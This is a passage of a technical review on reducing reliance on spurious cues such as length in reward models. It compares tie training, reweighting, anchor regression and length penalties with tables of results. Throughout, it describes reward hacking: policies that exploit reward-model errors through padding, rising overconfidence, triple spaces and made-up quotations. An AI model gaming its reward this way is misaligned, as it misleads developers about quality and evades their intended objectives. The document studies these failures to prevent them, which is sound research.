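RRM, a 2024 method, adds neutral pairs (ties) to reward-model training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out that RRM keeps many of these pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute. They therefore work out which ties most reduce reliance on spurious cues.

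If the reward model already gives both responses in a tie the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. The larger the difference m between the two scores, the stronger the correction. For normally distributed spurious features, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a difference of 2 gives more than three times the benefit of a difference of 1. A developer can therefore score all the candidate ties with the existing model and keep those with the largest differences. Individual ties can still increase reliance on spurious features, because training also readjusts the other weights.

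On a version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, the researchers added emojis to pairs of safe and unsafe responses, usually more to the safe one. Selecting ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 59.3% to 68.4%.

In both tasks, the researchers knew that the edits didn't affect which answer was right. With real responses, a large score difference may mean that one answer is better and the pair was wrongly labeled a tie. Selecting the largest differences would then pick out the worst labeling mistakes and teach the reward model to ignore real differences in quality. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't address how to construct reliable ties.

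### Reweighting existing pairs

Reweighting existing training pairs avoids the need for new ones. *Patterning in Practice* does this with susceptibilities, which estimate how a reward model's loss on a benchmark would change if each training pair were given more weight. The researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained network. If the versions that fit a pair well also tend to do well on RM-Bench's Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy there.

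They then set a target, such as better performance on Hard and worse on Easy, calculate the weights that should achieve it, and retrain. The table compares the results with corrections that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied to a finished reward model, FsfairX. The simplest correction subtracts one point per 1,000 characters. Another estimates the part of the reward that length explains and subtracts it. The paper's own method holds constant the activity of fewer than 2% of the network's neurons, chosen for their correlation with style.

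| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 | 66.9% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 56.6% | 17.0 | 66.4% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 52.6% | 29.4 | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, standard | 88.4% | 49.8% | 38.6 | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 22.8 | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 | 71.3% |
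| Style neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.9 | 71.2% |

Reweighting reduced the difference between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, but mostly by raising accuracy on one split while lowering it on the other. The fixed length penalty produced a similar tradeoff without any training, though on a different reward model. Removing the estimated length effect overcorrected, so the model then did better when the correct answer was plainer. Overall accuracy didn't change, so an average score wouldn't have revealed the new bias.

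The targets for reweighting and the main results both came from RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, which wasn't a target, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace a loss of accuracy on safety questions to a small class of pairs, and they confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. The same weights worked well for smaller and larger Gemma models, and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data.

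Reweighting can only use contrasts already in the data. If the longer response won every comparison, no set of positive weights could show that length is spurious. Anchor regression has a similar limitation when length never shifts separately from quality between batches.

### How the anchor penalty differs

| Method | Extra information needed | Guarantee | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
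| Anchor regression | Batches or other anchors | Worst-case error in linear models, for a set of shifts | Falls as γ grows |
| MMD penalty | The cue for every response | None under shifts | −16 to +28 points on biased review data |
| Ye and colleagues' method | Several cues for every response | None under shifts | +3.1 on RewardBench |
| Ng and colleagues' method | The cue for every response | Recovery of the useful factors, given unlimited data | Within 5 points of a model trained without the planted phrase |
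| CausalRM | None | None under shifts | +1.7 to +2.2 points |
| Tie training | Equally good pairs | Smaller spurious weights in linear models | Almost none on the hotel task |
| Reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the cue | None for the retrained network | −1.4 to −4.3 on RewardBench 2 |

Anchor regression allows partial reliance on a cue and relates the amount to the size of the expected shift. A small λ in the MMD penalty also allows partial reliance, but no theorem connects λ with a shift, so the developer has to choose it by trial and error. However, a developer who wants to stop a policy from gaining reward by padding may prefer to remove the reliance completely.

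The anchor penalty's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a list of cues. With vendor labels as the anchor, it might protect against a change in tone that nobody thought to measure, as long as tone varied between vendors. CausalRM and tie training share this advantage.

The kind of shift also differs, because most of these experiments weaken or reverse the correlation between the cue and the right answer. In a linear model, that changes the equation that generates the cue, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. A model with a cue coefficient of zero would still be safe from this shift, but anchor regression produces one only under the conditions described earlier. None of these experiments trained a reward model on several vendors or annotator groups and tested it on a new one, which is where the theoretical case for the anchor penalty is strongest.

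## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward

Training moves a policy's responses towards whatever raises the reward model's score, so the reward model's coefficients determine the direction and size of the shift. A change of vendor is different, because a new vendor differs from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Suppose the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights w. RLHF with penalty weight β then changes the average features by

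Σw / β

and leaves their spread as it was. This has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to the features of every response, which is the kind of shift anchor regression covers.

The match no longer holds when the reward isn't linear. If the reward includes q times the square of length, and length has variance 1, the variance of the policy's lengths becomes 1/(1 − 2q/β). It doubles when q is a quarter of β. When q reaches half of β, the reward for extra length grows faster than the penalty, so there is no best policy.

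### Covering 200 extra tokens

Suppose the anchor moved length by 50 tokens in either direction during training, and the policy adds 200 tokens. This shift is four times as large, and the robustness set grows with √γ, so γ must be at least 16 to cover it. In the first length example, with 50 tokens as the unit, setting γ to 16 lowers the coefficient from 0.67 under OLS to 2/(2 + 16), or 0.11. The extra 200 tokens then raise the predicted reward by 0.44 points instead of 2.67, and the average squared error after the shift is 4.8 instead of 10.3.

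For shifts inside the robustness set, the penalty also limits how much the model overrates the policy on average. The proof of Theorem 1 implies this limit, although the original paper doesn't draw it out:

average overrating ≤ √(γ × average of (part predicted by A)²)

In the example this is √(16 × 0.11²), which is the same 0.44.

A length coefficient of 0.11 still rewards padding, because length adds nothing to the true rating. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Best-of-N selection ranks N responses by reward and keeps the top one, using only the ranking. Among otherwise equal responses, it picks the longest whether the coefficient is 0.67 or 0.11.

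In RLHF, both the size of the coefficient and β matter. If length is the only feature, the model with γ = 16 is the OLS model divided by six, and training against it is the same as training against OLS with a β six times larger. Lamparth and colleagues note that RLHF software commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, which would completely undo the reduction. With other features in the model, the anchor penalty also changes the weight of length relative to them, which rescaling can't undo.

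The required γ therefore also depends on β, as the following new and unpublished calculation shows. Suppose β is set so that the policy trained against OLS adds 200 tokens. By the formula above, the shift is 6 units for each point of the length coefficient. At γ = 4 the coefficient is 0.33, so the policy adds 2 units, or 100 tokens, which is the largest shift that γ = 4 covers. A γ of 16 is more than this policy needs, because lowering the coefficient also makes the policy lengthen its answers less. If the developer then makes β ten times smaller, the policy trained with γ = 16 adds 333 tokens, which is more than γ = 16 covers. At this smaller β, a policy's shift is covered only if it is trained with a γ of about 23 or more.

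All of this assumes that the anchor moves only length. If it moves expertise instead, as in the mirror-image example, a γ of 16 raises the length coefficient from 1.33 to 1.89. The same 200 tokens then add 7.6 points to the reward instead of 5.3.

### Why a low prediction error isn't enough

A policy can gain a lot of reward from a rare mistake in the reward model. For example, a reward model might be correct except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. This adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. With β = 1, however, RLHF multiplies the odds of that response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If all the other responses have equal rewards, its share of the policy's output rises from 0.01% to 69%.

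Weaker optimisation is safer. With best-of-64 selection, the overrated response turns up among the candidates for only 0.6% of prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Fluri and colleagues that a bound on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee that the resulting policy is close to the best one. Theorem 1 has the same limitation because it covers only shifts that are independent of the noise, whereas a policy that favours overrated responses is selecting on the model's errors. A large error can also be harmless. A model that scores every response two points too low has a squared error of 4 but leads to the same policy as a perfect model.

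Accuracy on fixed data is still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and outcome quality was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality.

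### A length penalty that made answers worse

Removing one spurious cue from the reward may lead the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

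| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With the larger penalty, the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only length and that benchmark would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems.

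The proposed explanation, which is plausible but not established, is that a length penalty discourages hedging, to which reward models already tend to give lower scores. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from worse answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward depended more on confidence in the new policy's responses. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%, and the study used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

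There was also little padding to remove, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens and every response was capped at 256. Estimating how much this reward model overvalued length might have led to a far smaller correction, or none.

It may be hard to predict which cue takes over. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals, which are almost the opposite of overconfidence.

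### A length correction that failed within prompts

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a trained reward model by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length over many responses and subtracting the curve from the rewards. The paper reports consistent gains in length-controlled win rate across four pairings of language model and reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses per prompt. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and the result within prompts was different. The table gives the average correlation within a prompt before and after the correction. A win rate above 50% means the corrected model's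 choices beat the original model's.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Correlation, school maths | Accuracy, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
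| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the correlation within prompts ended up negative for all four recent models and stronger than before for three of them. On the maths problems, it grew in the positive direction for all four. The effects on quality were mostly small, but AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points in maths.

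A likely reason is that the fitted curve mixes the slope within prompts with the slope between them. Suppose an extra 100 tokens is associated with 0.1 more reward among answers to the same prompt, but with 0.3 more when all prompts are pooled. Subtracting 0.3 per 100 tokens leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt, so the policy gains reward by writing answers that are too short.

Anchor regression on ratings can fail in the same way. If the anchor is the prompt source, a large γ pulls the length coefficient towards the slope between sources, but the policy is rewarded for differences between answers to one prompt. Using a randomly assigned length instruction as the anchor avoids this, provided that the same prompts receive both instructions. Training on comparisons also avoids it, because they are always between answers to the same prompt.

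Fein and colleagues' method estimates its correction from long and short answers to the same prompt. In the same test, it moved the AlpacaEval correlation towards zero for all five reward models. It improved the win rate for four of them, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's fell to 46.2%.

### Why tests on fixed data can't settle it

The same correction can help one policy and harm another. In the linear case, setting the length coefficient a to zero changes another feature's average by −aκ/β, where κ is the covariance between that feature and length in the starting policy's responses. When a is positive, confidence rises if shorter answers tend to be more confident (κ < 0), and completeness falls if longer answers tend to be more complete (κ > 0).

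Lamparth and colleagues' proof compares four starting policies while keeping the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed. One policy improves without relying more on another spurious cue, one improves but relies more on another cue, one relies more on another cue without improving, and one gets worse. No score computed on the test data can distinguish these cases, even if the true reward of every test response is known. Error on left-out annotation batches is such a score, so it can help choose γ for predicting ratings but can't show that a policy is safe to train.

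They also prove that measuring the policies' own responses is enough, if the measurements include the true reward and every spurious cue of concern. In practice, they recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with all the needed evidence reported.

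### When annotators wanted the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, studied what happens when a correction removes too much. They tested two existing methods on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. One balances the training data so that the chosen answer is longer as often as it is shorter. The other, ODIN, gives the network separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output.

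The proposed method, ALBM, keeps the length output but multiplies it by a weight that the network predicts from the prompt. A policy was trained against each reward model, and GPT-4o compared that policy's answers with those of the policy trained against the standard reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when annotators chose the longer answer | Errors when they chose the shorter | Policy's mean length (tokens) | Wins and losses against the standard policy |
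|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

These are the two methods mentioned at the start that more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer. Some increase is unavoidable, because any model that rewards length less will do worse on those pairs and better on the rest. The drop in overall accuracy is more informative because it means that length helped to predict the annotators' judgments, though not that those judgments were right. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won, without checking whether it was better.

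The policies' results give some support to the view that the extra length was useful. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged 198 tokens. Balancing the data produced answers shorter than that, and they lost much more often than they won. ALBM's answers were shorter than the standard policy's and won more often. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, but that can't explain why ALBM won.

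The evidence that ALBM improves accuracy is weaker. It beat the standard reward model on WebGPT and a dialogue dataset, but was slightly less accurate on technical questions and when built on either of two other language models.

### Would the anchor penalty avoid these failures?

No experiment answers this, so the case on each side rests on the linear theory and on results for other methods.

The best argument for the anchor penalty is that, with a random length instruction as the anchor, it estimates the value of extra length from ratings instead of assuming that length has no value. Balanced data and ODIN had no check on that assumption. The penalty can also let the value of length vary by kind of prompt, as ALBM does. For comparison data, a developer could use a separate length-instruction anchor for each category of prompt, provided the model's features let it reward length differently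 in each.

The penalty also acts on every feature the anchor shifts, including those nobody has named. If brief answers are more confident and more often wrong, and annotators notice, their ratings will count against that combination of traits, which a fixed length penalty does not take into account.

Shinoda and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for several cues together may help. They used corrected reward models to label training data for two language models, pairing each with two reward models. In all four pairings, a fixed length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 3 to 7 points but lowered the ordinary win rate by a similar amount. Suppressing neurons linked to five style cues raised the length-controlled rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the ordinary rate rose in three of the four pairings. With suppression, however, the policies' answers hardly changed in length,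 so the smaller trade-off may simply reflect a milder correction.

The main argument against the anchor penalty is that, as shown earlier, it does not constrain the reward along directions that no anchor moved. If an instruction to be brief also makes answers more confident, the reward model can reward both length and confidence as long as the two effects cancel under that instruction. A policy can then gain reward by becoming more confident without getting shorter.

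Optimisation makes such gaps worse than an ordinary change of data would. The policy moves in the direction of the reward's weights, adjusted for how the features vary together. A large γ removes the weight from directions the anchors moved and leaves it in directions they didn't, so the policy moves towards the region the guarantee doesn't cover.

In the earlier example, one batch variable moved length and formatting together, and neither cue affected the true rating. The following calculation, also new, uses that example to show the size of the problem. It assumes that the two cues vary independently with variance 1 in the starting policy, and that β = 0.2.

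| Method | Weight on length, formatting | Policy's change in length, formatting | Reward gained from the two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.80, −0.40 | +4.0, −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 0.71, −0.59 | +3.5, −2.9 | 4.2 |
| Limit of large γ | 0.67, −0.67 | +3.3, −3.3 | 4.4 |
| Abstaining in unseen directions (γ = 5) | 0.09, 0.09 | +0.4, +0.4 | 0.08 |

Raising γ gives the policy slightly more undeserved reward than OLS does. The abstaining method from Kostin and colleagues removes nearly all of this undeserved reward by giving no weight to directions that the anchors never moved. But it also discards useful features that no batch moved separately, which probably include most of the useful features in a real reward model.

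Some of the open directions are attributes that nobody would think to vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model from their length-penalty experiment. The reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a strong language model rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Annotation batches are unlikely to differ in how often they contain triple spaces, so no value of γ would discourage them. A policy might never produce triple spaces if they are rare enough in its starting distribution, but if it did, training would reinforce them.

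A developer can bring such directions into the data by having people rate the new policy's responses and treating the round of training as an anchor. The policy is fixed before its responses are rated, so those ratings can't influence which round a response belongs to. The next reward model would be penalised for overrating whatever the last policy learned to exploit. However, each round adds only one direction, and with thousands of features, the next policy could exploit many others.
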